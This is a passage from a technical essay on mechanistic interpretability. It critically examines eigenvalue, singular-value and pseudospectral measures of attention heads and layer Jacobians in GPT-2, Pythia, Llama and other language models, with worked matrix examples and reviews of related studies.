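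Causal masking makes the coefficient much less useful. BOS attends only to itself, so if even one other token gives BOS no weight, their attention doesn't overlap and the coefficient is 1. Rola avoided decoder-only language models for this reason. Li's L4H11 has a coefficient of 1.000, which rules nothing out. Multiplying the layers' largest singular values also gives a poor bound on the norm of the depth product. The bound was too large by at least nine orders of magnitude in every model Li tested. If the patterns are available, it is easier to multiply them and measure the product.

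### Removing the sink from Llama

Sinks tend to occur together with massive activations, which are a few coordinates of the residual stream that reach thousands of times the usual size, mainly at BOS. To test whether these activations cause the sinks, Li held the three largest of these coordinates at zero or at their median throughout Llama-3-8B.

Average attention to BOS fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the deflated Kreiss constant rose from 1.41 to 7.44, close to the null. Attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. Clamping three random coordinates instead had no such effect. The experiment shows that Llama's sinks depend on the three coordinates. It provides less new evidence about damping, because the deflated Kreiss constant can be large only once attention has moved away from BOS.

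The intervention is also drastic. It raised the model's loss from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 from guessing uniformly over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Li ran it on only eight passages. A narrower experiment in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) supports the causal claim. It removed only what the first MLP in Llama-3-8B adds at BOS. The massive activations did not form, and the share of heads with a strong sink fell from 85–100 percent to zero.

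In the other two models, clamping had little effect on the sinks. Attention to BOS rose from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. Li concludes that models with full rotary encoding and RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation, form sinks from a few coordinates, and that the others form them elsewhere.

Other experiments on the same two models make the contrast less sharp. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues limited the size of the massive activations in Pythia-410m, sinks tended to weaken, though irregularly. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink to a constant term in the queries, which matches the key that the first MLP produces from the first position's vector. When they zeroed the three columns of the key projection that read the massive coordinates, 65 percent of the attention to the first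 position remained. Zeroing three random columns changed nothing, so the massive coordinates do contribute to GPT-2's sink but account for only part of it.

Li's clamp may have missed this contribution because it changes much more than the keys. For example, removing the largest coordinates makes layer normalisation divide by a smaller number, which enlarges everything else at BOS. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader point that the mechanism depends on the architecture. It shows that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain.

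### A contest between two sets of features

Li compared eigenvalues and pseudospectra in a prediction contest whose main rules were fixed beforehand. One set of features contained eigenvalue measures and simpler statistics, such as spectral radii, norms, the Dobrushin coefficient and the attention to BOS. The other contained deflated Kreiss constants, pseudospectral measures and departures from normality. Regressions used each set alone, and then both together, to predict six properties of held-out heads. The second set won if it predicted a property better than the first, or improved the prediction when added to the first, under two ways of scaling the data.

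| Property to predict | Where the pseudospectral set won |
|---|---|
| How much of A_dev's effect persists under repeated multiplication | All three models |
| Largest norm of any power | GPT-2 and Llama |
| Growth after the first power | Pythia |
| Attention to the previous token | GPT-2 and Llama |
| Induction behaviour | None |
| Damage to the model when the head is removed | None |

Li notes that the third row is nearly a tautology. In one comparison, the pseudospectral features raised the share of variance explained by 0.67, but that share fell to 0.005 without the Kreiss constant. The success therefore reflects the Kreiss matrix theorem rather than a discovery about transformers. Li counts the property as a negative result overall.

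The same objection applies, less strongly, to the first two rows. Persistence and largest norm are also properties of the powers of A_dev, so a researcher who has the matrix can compute them directly instead of predicting them. Some of the margins are also narrow. Depending on the scaling, the pseudospectral set explained 45 or 46 percent of the variance in persistence in Llama, and the eigenvalue set explained 42 or 31 percent.

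Attention to the previous token is a fairer test because it concerns what a head does, not how its matrix multiplies. In GPT-2, adding the pseudospectral features raised the share of variance explained by 0.13 under one scaling and 0.57 under the other, so the size of the benefit is hard to state. The gain did not depend on the Kreiss constant. In Pythia, the features helped under only one scaling, which Li counts as a failure. Li began requiring success under both scalings after seeing how unstable the results were, but this rule makes the test harder to pass. In practice, one can identify a previous-token head by measuring how much weight lies just below the diagonal of its attention pattern.

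The last row matters most for finding important heads from a spectrum. Neither set predicted which heads any of the three models depends on. The variance explained was about zero, and both sets identified the five most important heads no better than chance. Li found a similar limit in a study of QK matrices and suggests that a head's importance depends on how it connects to other components, not on any single matrix.

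The OV matrix could still be a predictor, because the contest tested only features from attention patterns and QK matrices. Two heads with identical patterns can write completely different things to the residual stream, and removing a head that writes almost nothing does no damage, regardless of how its pattern behaves under multiplication.

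## Layer Jacobians with their non-normal part removed

Products of attention patterns leave out OV matrices and MLPs. In a May 2026 study, Fernando and Guitchounts included both by computing a local linear map for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. To test how much eigenvalues leave out, they kept all of each map's eigenvalues and removed its non-normal part.

If a layer's input changes by a small vector δ, its output changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. Because the layer is nonlinear, J depends on the input. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream at the last token of each of 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They computed one Jacobian per sample and layer, averaged the 1,000 matrices for each layer, and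 computed eigenvalues from the averages.

Each Jacobian was computed as though the token stood alone. A softmax over one position gives it a weight of 1, so every head attends fully to its own position and the QK matrices have no effect. The attention part of the Jacobian is then the sum of the layer's OV matrices times the derivative of the normalisation. Li found that in ordinary text, heads give much of their attention to other positions, especially the beginning-of-sequence token. The Jacobians therefore overstate how strongly the OV matrices act on a position's own content.

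### What the skip connection adds

A layer adds its result f(h) to its input h. The path that carries h forward unchanged is the skip connection, and its derivative is the identity matrix. The Jacobian is therefore

J = I + R,

where R is the Jacobian of the layer's own computation. If Rv = λv, then Jv = (1 + λ)v. The skip connection thus adds 1 to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. An eigenvalue of −1 in R becomes 0 in J, which means that the layer cancels a small change in that direction.

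The skip connection can also make a layer look more normal than its own computation is. Suppose R has rows (0, 3) and (0, 0), so its departure from normality is 1. Adding the identity gives J = I + R, with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) and a departure of 0.90. If the 3 were 0.3, R would still have a departure of 1, but J would have a departure of only 0.21. In both cases, the identity leaves the non-normal part unchanged but increases the norm by which the measure divides.

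In Llama, J's departure from normality falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones, and the ratio of R's norm to J's falls from 0.963 to 0.518. Dividing J's departure by this ratio gives R's departure. If the extremes of both measurements come from the same layers, R's departure falls only from about 0.94 to 0.91. Nearly all of the apparent trend towards normality therefore comes from the identity's growing share of J.

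Fernando and Guitchounts reach a similar conclusion with a measure called self-alignment, which compares the 64 input directions that a matrix stretches most with the 64 directions it maps them to. In Llama, self-alignment rises from 0.04 to 0.70 for J but stays below about 0.20 for R.

Before training, OLMo's middle and late layers are nearly symmetric, with average self-alignments of 0.95 and 0.98 and eigenvalues close to 1. Training lowers the average self-alignments to 0.65 and 0.86. Non-normality in these layers is therefore partly learned, but these are measurements of J, so the drop could come from R becoming less normal, R growing larger, or both.

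Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied R in Llama 3.1 8B. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of its symmetric part were negative, compared with about half for a random matrix. When a layer's output opposed the previous layer's, the eigenvalues along the strongest components of the previous output clustered near −1 and 0.5. They interpret −1 as full reversal, because the skip connection adds 1 to it, giving 0. But the symmetric part leaves out what the layer writes perpendicular to its input, which can be large when R is strongly non-normal.

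### Complex eigenvalues and rotation

About 98 percent of the eigenvalues are complex. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret each complex pair as a plane that the layer rotates while stretching or shrinking it. They argue that earlier studies missed this because singular values discard phase, the angle of a complex eigenvalue. The identity and a 90-degree rotation, for example, have the same singular values but different eigenvalues.

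Singular values alone discard information about a matrix, including any rotation. The full singular value decomposition determines the whole matrix because it also includes the singular vectors, which specify where each input direction goes. The removal experiment shows that eigenvalues alone discard information too.

The 98 percent is also close to what a random matrix would produce. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved that a large n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average, as Luh (2016) recounts in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues*. For n = 4,096 that is about 51, so almost 99 percent are complex. Adding the identity doesn't change this, because it shifts only the real parts. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the rotation. The pair 1 ± 0.01i counts as complex but corresponds to a rotation of only about half a degree.

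Llama's early layers are strongly non-normal and stretch some directions about a million times more than others, whereas a pure rotation is a normal matrix that stretches every direction equally. Fernando and Guitchounts call these layers "near-pure rotators" because of their low self-alignment, which means that a layer's strongest outputs point away from the inputs that produce them. Low self-alignment can occur without complex eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) has only the real eigenvalue 1, but it sends (0, 1) to (3, 1), about 72 degrees away.

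The polar decomposition would measure rotation more directly. It factors a matrix into a stretch along perpendicular axes followed by a rotation or reflection. For the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), the rotation is about 56 degrees. *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* adds that the stretch and the rotation can be applied in either order if and only if the matrix is normal.

### The effective rank of the full product

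Multiplying the Jacobians of all layers gives a linear estimate of how a small change at the start affects the final residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the singular values of this product by their effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k² / Σσ_j².

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. In Llama it is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive.

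That conclusion is too strong, because effective rank measures how evenly the squared norm is distributed, not how many directions survive. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 shrinks none of its 101 directions, yet its effective rank is 20. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) defines effective rank with unsquared singular values, which gives 89 for the same matrix. A low effective rank can mean that a network amplifies a few directions strongly, suppresses the others, or both.

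The calculation also kept at most 512 singular values for Llama. Dropping the smallest ones can only lower the effective rank, so the last layer's true value is probably above 436. The same limit applies to OLMo's full product, whose effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after. Training clearly concentrates the product, but the limit makes it hard to say by how much.

### A Schur decomposition by hand

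The removal experiment uses the Schur decomposition, which writes a square matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*.

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, and Q* is its conjugate transpose. Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, while N has non-zero entries only above the diagonal. The matrix P used earlier, with rows (5, −4) and (2, −1), has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and can be decomposed in four steps:

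1. Take an eigenvector and scale it to length 1. For eigenvalue 1, this gives q₁ = (1, 1)/√2.
2. Choose a perpendicular unit vector, q₂ = (−1, 1)/√2, which is not an eigenvector.
3. Apply P to q₂. The result is (−9, −3)/√2, which equals −6q₁ + 3q₂.
4. Write P in terms of q₁ and q₂. Its rows become (1, −6) and (0, 3).

The eigenvalues are now on the diagonal, and the −6 is the non-normal part. For a larger matrix, one repeats the procedure in the remaining dimensions.

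Replacing −6 with 0 and returning to the original coordinates gives the symmetric matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its eigenvalues are still 3 and 1, but its singular values are now 3 and 1 too, compared with 6.77 and 0.44 for P. The effective rank rises from 1.03 to 1.38. In the toy model where P is an OV matrix, attending to token 2 now raises that token's own logit by 2 instead of lowering it by 1.

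The singular values multiply to 3 in both cases, because the product of a matrix's singular values always equals the product of its eigenvalues' absolute values. A larger non-normal part therefore has to stretch one direction more and another less. In two dimensions this always lowers the effective rank, but in higher dimensions the effective rank can also rise, because the non-normal part may strengthen weak directions.

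The matrix left after removal is not unique. Starting from P's other eigenvector, (2, 1), gives the triangular rows (3, −6) and (0, 1). Removing the −6 leaves the matrix with rows (2.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.4), which has the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. *What Is a Schur Decomposition?* (2022) explains that the eigenvalues can appear in any order and that the order doesn't affect the norm of N. But the order can affect a product of several layers, because it changes how their directions line up.

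### Scaling only the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts kept Q and Λ from each layer's average Jacobian and multiplied N by a factor between 0 and 2. They then multiplied the modified Jacobians together and measured the effective rank of the product.

| | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
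| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate calculation. Untrained OLMo stayed nearly flat over the same range. One would expect this if its layers were close to the identity and had little non-normality to scale, though the limit of 512 singular values could also hide some variation.

The norm of the product of the layer Jacobians grew by several orders of magnitude as their non-normal part increased. When every Jacobian is normal, the product's largest singular value cannot exceed the product of the layers' largest eigenvalue magnitudes. It can exceed this limit when the Jacobians are non-normal.

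Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the growth as transient amplification. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues had used the same decomposition in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) for recurrent networks, which apply one matrix at every time step. The term "transient amplification" fits transformer layers less well because each layer has a different matrix and many eigenvalues already predict growth. Even in Llama's middle layers, 17 to 30 percent of the eigenvalues are larger than 1 in absolute value.

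The experiment establishes that the layers' eigenvalues are a poor summary of their combined effect. With every eigenvalue fixed, the effective rank of Llama's product ranges from 45.4 to 2.5. Fernando and Guitchounts go further and attribute the bottleneck to the non-normal part rather than the eigenvalues. Their explanation fits OLMo, where removing that part brings the effective rank close to its untrained level. It fits Llama less well, since an effective rank of 45 is still low when the calculation's maximum is 512.

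### What the controls separate

Removing N also makes the layer's own computation much smaller. By the estimates above, N accounts for 82 to 89 percent of R's squared norm in Llama, so removing it leaves R with about a third to two-fifths of its original norm. This reduction could by itself raise the effective rank. Everett found that in untrained feedforward networks, shrinking each block's contribution relative to the skip connection preserves effective rank across depth.

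Fernando and Guitchounts replaced N with a random Gaussian matrix of the same norm to test whether the size of N explains the result. The effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. So a large addition to the normal part is not enough to produce the bottleneck.

This replacement changes the eigenvalues, although they describe it as preserving them. N leaves the eigenvalues unchanged because all its non-zero entries lie above the diagonal, whereas the Gaussian matrix has non-zero entries everywhere. The control therefore changes both the eigenvalues and the structure of N. A random matrix with entries only above the diagonal would have kept the eigenvalues fixed.

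A more informative control kept Λ and N but replaced each layer's Q with a random one. This preserves each layer's eigenvalues, singular values and departure from normality, and changes only the alignment between layers. In Llama, the effective rank rose only from its trained value of 7.1 to 16.5, but in OLMo it rose from 55.5 to 305. OLMo's bottleneck therefore depends mainly on how its layers line up, which no single layer's spectrum can reveal.

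Direct measurements of alignment are consistent with this difference. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 main output directions of each layer with the 64 main input directions of the next. On average, the overlap was at chance level in Llama and about twice chance in OLMo.

They also repeated the experiment on R, adding the identity back after scaling its non-normal part. Removal now raised the effective rank 7.7 times in Llama, compared with 6.4 times in the original experiment, and the results for the other models barely changed. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the skip connection does not cause the bottleneck. But R and J can share the same Q and N, so the two procedures should produce exactly the same matrices:

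I + Q(Λ − I + cN)Q* = Q(Λ + cN)Q*.

The agreement therefore provides no new evidence about the skip connection. The small difference in Llama may come from the order of the eigenvalues or from rounding, and its size suggests how much such details affect the result.

### Averaged matrices and small changes

An average Jacobian may not resemble the Jacobian of any actual input. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 3), (0, 1) and (1, −3), (0, 1) are both strongly non-normal, but their average is the identity. Averaging normal matrices can also produce a non-normal one. A 90-degree rotation, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and a swap of the two coordinates, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), are both normal, but their average has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so its eigenvalues are zero and its departure from normality is 1.

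In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed Jacobians from a middle layer to the output in four language models. The singular values of the average Jacobian differed markedly from those of the Jacobians for individual inputs. Their analysis shows that averaging weakens responses that vary between contexts and preserves those that stay the same. The skip connection contributes the same identity matrix for every input, so averaging may make a layer look more normal than it is for a typical input. The product of average Jacobians can also differ from the average of the products. Repeating the removal experiment on individual inputs would avoid both problems.

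Even an exact Jacobian for one input describes only small changes around that input. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions where small perturbations of the residual stream have little effect on later layers. A larger perturbation can leave the plateau and have an effect that the Jacobian does not predict. How large it must be depends on its direction.

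Multiplying the Jacobian by the layer's input also doesn't reproduce the layer's output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that *detached* Jacobians come much closer because they hold the nonlinear terms fixed at their values for a given input. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a study that used detached Jacobians and found a similar concentration across depth in Llama 3.2 3B, so the bottleneck is less likely to be an artefact of ordinary Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts did not run any of the models with the non-normal part removed, so the effect on the models' predictions is unknown.

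## Which measure answers which question

Eigenvalues and singular values each describe only part of what a matrix does, so the right measure depends on what we want to know about the attention head.

| Question | What to compute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does attending to a token raise that token's own logit? | Diagonal of the token-level OV circuit, and each token's rank within its column | Inputs that differ from the chosen token vectors |
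| Does the head copy on average, and how much of its output is copying? | Trace, and trace divided by the sum of the singular values | A suppressed minority of tokens |
| Does the head write towards every possible input? | Eigenvalues of the symmetric part | Whether the opposed inputs ever occur |
| Which input does the head amplify most, and what does it write in response? | Largest singular value, with both of its singular vectors | Whether that input ever occurs |
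| How much does the head write on real text? | Output size averaged over the inputs it receives | Whether later layers use the output |
| Would a small change to the matrix move its eigenvalues? | Pseudospectrum | Whether a change to the weights could have that form |
| What happens if the same matrix acts many times? | Eigenvalues for the limit, norms of the powers before it | Nothing, but a standard transformer does not do this |
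| Does the model's behaviour depend on the head? | Ablation | Other heads that can take over |

### Fold the normalisation weights first

Folding layer normalisation's learned weights into the value matrix changes W_V to W_V Γ and the OV matrix M to MΓ, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of those weights.

Folding multiplies M by Γ on one side only, so it changes the eigenvalues as well as the singular values, and it can reverse an eigenvalue's sign. Suppose a head reads the direction (2, −1) and writes (1, 1). Both rows of its OV matrix are (2, −1), and the matrix has a non-zero eigenvalue of 1 and a largest singular value of 3.16. Folding in normalisation weights of 1 and 3 changes both rows to (2, −3), the eigenvalue to −1 and the largest singular value to 5.10.

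The folded matrix is better to analyse because its input, apart from the division by the spread, is in the same stream coordinates as its output. Analysing the unfolded matrix means comparing the output with a rescaled copy of the input. TransformerLens folds by default and also centres the matrices that write to the stream, so a head's copying score there may differ from one computed from the original weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that such preprocessing substantially changes composition scores too.

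Layer normalisation's mean subtraction is a projection, so the non-zero eigenvalues are the same whether it is applied to the head's input, its output or both. The singular values can differ, so it is safer to apply the subtraction to both when computing them.

### A copying score that includes the non-normal part

The weak point of the eigenvalue copying score is its denominator, which omits whatever the eigenvalues miss. Replacing it with the sum of the singular values gives a trace-to-singular-value score:

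score = tr M / Σσ_k.

A literature search found no earlier use of this ratio as a copying score. The nearest precedent is *ReDeEP*, which estimates copying from the trace but does not divide by the singular values.

The singular value decomposition shows what the ratio measures. It writes M as a sum of terms σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, in which the head reads the unit vector v_k and writes along the unit vector u_k. The trace of u_k v_kᵀ is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle φ_k between them. Therefore

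score = Σσ_k cos φ_k / Σσ_k.

The score is the average cosine between what the head reads and what it writes, weighted by amplification. It equals 1 only if u_k = v_k wherever σ_k is positive. Then M is a sum of terms σ_k v_k v_kᵀ, so it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Conversely, any non-zero symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues scores 1, because its singular values are its eigenvalues.

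The score also equals the eigenvalue copying score times Σ|λ_k|/Σσ_k, whenever the eigenvalue copying score is defined. This factor is at most 1, so the score is never further from zero than the eigenvalue copying score.

A high score also limits how strongly the head can oppose any input. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part of M add up to the trace, and their absolute values add up to at most Σσ_k. The negative ones can therefore total at most

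½ (Σσ_k − tr M) = ½ (1 − score) Σσ_k

in absolute value. For the constructed matrices P, N and B, this limit is close to the true value.

| | P | N | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Sum of singular values | 7.21 | 10 | 10.16 |
| Trace-to-singular-value score | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Eigenvalue copying score | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Strongest opposition allowed by the new score | −1.61 | −5 | −4.18 |
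| Actual lowest eigenvalue of the symmetric part | −1.16 | −5 | −4.10 |

The limit is weaker for a head with many dimensions. If 64 singular values all equal 1, a head that copies 61 directions perfectly and reverses the other three still scores 0.91. The new score is still an average, so a claim about particular tokens requires the diagonal and the rank test that McDougall and colleagues used.

### Where singular values mislead

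Eigenvalues have one advantage over singular values, which is that they don't depend on the coordinates chosen for the residual stream. If we change those coordinates with an invertible matrix C and adjust every weight that reads from the stream or writes to it, the OV matrix M becomes CMC⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The singular values generally stay the same only if C is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform scaling.

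Shrinking the first coordinate of the matrix B by a factor of 100 gives a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.9). The eigenvalues are still 0.9, but the largest singular value falls from 10.08 to 0.95 and the trace-to-singular-value score rises from 0.18 to 0.998. B's tenfold amplification therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and it would be arbitrary if the coordinates were.

The singular values are not arbitrary in the toy model, because B's coordinates are logits and the softmax fixes their scale. The same holds for any token-level OV circuit. The change of coordinates C cancels out of W_U W_O W_V W_E, so it leaves the product's singular values unchanged, along with its eigenvalues. Within the residual stream, layer normalisation partly fixes the scale. It divides by a vector's spread, so stretching some coordinates more than others would change the model's output. But a later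 layer may respond strongly to a short component and not at all to a long one, so length in the stream is only a rough guide to importance.

The most amplified input may also never occur, as with P. Singular values are never negative, so they don't show whether the circuit reinforces or suppresses an input. The sign of the cosine between the two vectors of a singular pair shows which, if the circuit uses the same directions for the same content when it reads and writes. Neither vector is enough alone, because reversing both leaves the matrix unchanged.

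When two singular values are nearly equal, even the singular vectors are unreliable. A tiny change in the matrix can greatly rotate the two read directions and the two write directions. Only the plane spanned by each pair is stable. For the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal, any full set of orthogonal unit vectors can serve as the singular vectors.

### What singular vectors have revealed

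Two researchers first used singular vectors to interpret attention heads in 2022. They multiplied the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's OV matrices by the unembedding and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each vector. In one head, separate vectors corresponded to writing, recordings, journals and social media. The list for a head's first vector often contained only very common words, and random matrices produced no meaningful lists.

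In causal tests of some vectors, deleting a "fire" direction from one head lowered the probability of "fire" in a prompt that called for it, and deleting an "ice" direction from the same head raised it. Deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Campregher and colleagues still used the token-list method in 2025.

Later work uses both the left and right singular vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the decomposition to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and treats each pair of singular vectors as a direction the head reads and a direction it writes. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) also decomposes the QK matrix. In its account, a head passes information between two tokens when they activate a matching pair of QK singular vectors and a direction that the OV matrix reads, and the corresponding singular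 values are large enough.

Large singular values are a poor guide to which directions a task needs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and trained masks to keep as few singular directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. Keeping the directions selected by the masks preserved predictions much better than keeping those with the largest singular values. They tested three tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

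| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before and after | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 79%, 70% | 0.77 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 96.8% | 77%, 75% | 0.86 |
| Choosing a greater number | 95.2% | Not reported | 0.33 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal, but that description fits the pronoun task better than the other two. In the OV and MLP matrices, the masks filled the removed directions with activations from an altered prompt instead of deleting them. The experiment therefore shows which directions carry the difference between the two prompts, and the model may still depend on the others.

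Some heads combine unrelated functions, and a single copying score averages over them. In L9H6, which helps move the correct name to the end of the sentence, the first singular direction responds to the first token of the text, the seventh separates names from action words, and the 28th responds to names in general.

### Sparse attention scores

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used singular vectors to explain individual attention scores. If the QK matrix has singular values σ_k and singular vectors u_k and v_k, the score between positions i and j is

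Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j).

They ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts and looked at cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token. From the 64 terms of each score, they discarded the largest possible set whose sum was zero or less. This usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

A small count is weak evidence by itself, because the same rule would typically leave only three or four terms from 64 independent Gaussian numbers with a positive sum. Heads also used the same terms across prompts, which is stronger evidence. The previous-token head L4H11 relied mainly on one term, while L3H0, which detects repeated tokens and so has to compare all their features, used many.

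Franco and Crovella then traced which earlier heads had written the relevant components. About half of the heads on the most frequent connections belonged to the known IOI circuit (precision 0.52), and they included about two thirds of the circuit's heads (recall 0.69). Removing a traced component usually hurt performance on the task and doubling it helped, even though these edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1 percent.

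Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ran the missing null comparison in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They measured how unevenly the terms contribute in Pythia-160M's IOI heads. The contributions became more concentrated during training, but not when the singular vectors were randomly rotated and every singular value was kept the same. The terms with the smallest singular values often contributed the most, which is further evidence against ranking directions by amplification.

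They also proved when a singular vector should match a feature, meaning a direction that represents some concept. Suppose a head should attend only when feature x is present at the query and feature y at the key. After training, its QK matrix has a single pair of singular vectors, proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹ x and Σ_Y⁻¹ y,

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the sums of the outer products of all query features and all key features. The vectors match x and y exactly if the features spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise they tilt away from directions that many other features share, and multiplying by Σ_X or Σ_Y undoes the tilt. In a toy model with features about as uneven as those of GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. In real models, Franco and colleagues could test only the predicted concentration, because nobody knows the true features in advance.

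### Weight the gain by real inputs

A data-weighted gain avoids the problem of inputs that never occur. Let x be the normalised vector that a head reads at an attended position, and let G be the average of xxᵀ over many such positions. The average squared length of Mx is then tr(MGMᵀ), so

gain = √( tr(MGMᵀ) / tr G ).

If the inputs spread evenly in all directions, the root-mean-square gain is the Frobenius norm of M divided by the square root of the width. Otherwise, each direction is weighted in proportion to how much of the input lies along it. For example, N amplifies token 2 tenfold and maps token 1 to zero. If 1 percent of the attended tokens are token 2 and the rest are token 1, N's gain is √(0.01 × 100) = 1.

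The matrix G also helps determine whether M amplifies or suppresses real inputs on average, because the mean of the dot product x · Mx is tr(MG). P adds 5 to token 1's logit when token 1 is attended to, and subtracts 1 from token 2's logit when token 2 is. If token 2 makes up 90 percent of attended tokens and token 1 the rest, the average change is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. P therefore suppresses attended tokens on average in such text, although its trace and both copying scores are positive.

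G should weight each position's xxᵀ by the attention the head gives that position. If a head mostly attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, one nearly constant vector will then dominate G. Subtracting the mean input before computing G gives the covariance, which measures only the part of the output that varies. The mean input adds a fixed vector to the output, much like a bias.

*Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026) uses a similar weighting for attention scores. It selects a subspace for comparing queries and keys and measures the resulting error with average outer products from real queries and real keys. Zhang's key-compression results also favour using data from real queries and keys.

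### Measures for pairs of heads

Two 2026 studies measure whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes, but they differ on whether to count singular values. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang uses the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, the normalised product norm described earlier. Its square is an average of squared cosines between written and read directions, with more weight on directions with larger singular values. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces and ignores singular values.

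Across the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two measures correlate at 0.84 to 0.89, depending on whether the later head uses the information in its queries, keys or values. Among pairs in the top 3 percent by either measure, the correlations are −0.25 to 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most for the pairs a researcher would look at first.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well the highest-ranked pairs identify 36 heads with labelled functions. The area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. Since a quarter of the 144 heads have labels, a random ranking would score about 0.25. The kernel scored 0.45 for both queries and keys but only 0.29 for values, where two general-purpose similarity measures did better. These results rely mainly on labels from the IOI circuit, which covers a single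 task.

In value composition, one head's OV matrix acts on another head's output. Wang found that 65 percent of such pairs in GPT-2 small align less than expected by chance, while 25 percent align more. All seven models in the study show the same imbalance. In most pairs, then, the later head's OV matrix picks up relatively little of what the earlier head wrote.

### Choose a null that matches the question

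Under a random rotation of what one component writes relative to what the other reads, the squared composition score averages exactly one over the width, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. The same kind of null works for the trace-to-singular-value score. Rotating a head's outputs at random leaves its singular values unchanged and gives the score a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

‖M‖_F / (√width × Σσ_k).

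For 64 equal singular values in GPT-2 small, this is about 0.005, so even a score of 0.05 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

Comparison with a rotation null shows that training aligned something, which is true of most heads. On average, 47 percent of GPT-2 small's head pairs were at least two standard deviations above Wang's rotation null. To find unusual pairs, Wang compared each one with other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A copying head likewise needs to be compared with both its rotated version and the model's other heads.

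These calculations take little compute because none of them requires the full OV matrix. Reversing the order of the product gives the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O, which has the same trace as M. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) uses the same reordering for products of two heads' QK matrices. For the singular values, let W_O = Q_O R_O and W_Vᵀ = Q_V R_V, where Q_O and Q_V have orthonormal columns. The 64 × 64 matrix R_O R_Vᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as M. Wang used similar reductions to map every connection in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

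### Pseudospectra need twice the head dimension

TransformerLens computes eigenvalues from the small matrix W_V W_O, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full OV matrix but not the same pseudospectra, so it shouldn't be used to compute those. For example, N multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and writes the result to the first, so its W_V W_O is the single number 0. A change of size 0.1 can move that number only to 0.1, but a change of the same size to N can move an eigenvalue to about 1. Factoring the same OV matrix differently can also change the pseudospectra of W_V W_O.

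The remedy is to keep every direction that the head reads or writes. In GPT-2 small these span at most 128 dimensions. Let Q be a matrix whose orthonormal columns span them, and compute

H = (QᵀW_O)(W_V Q).

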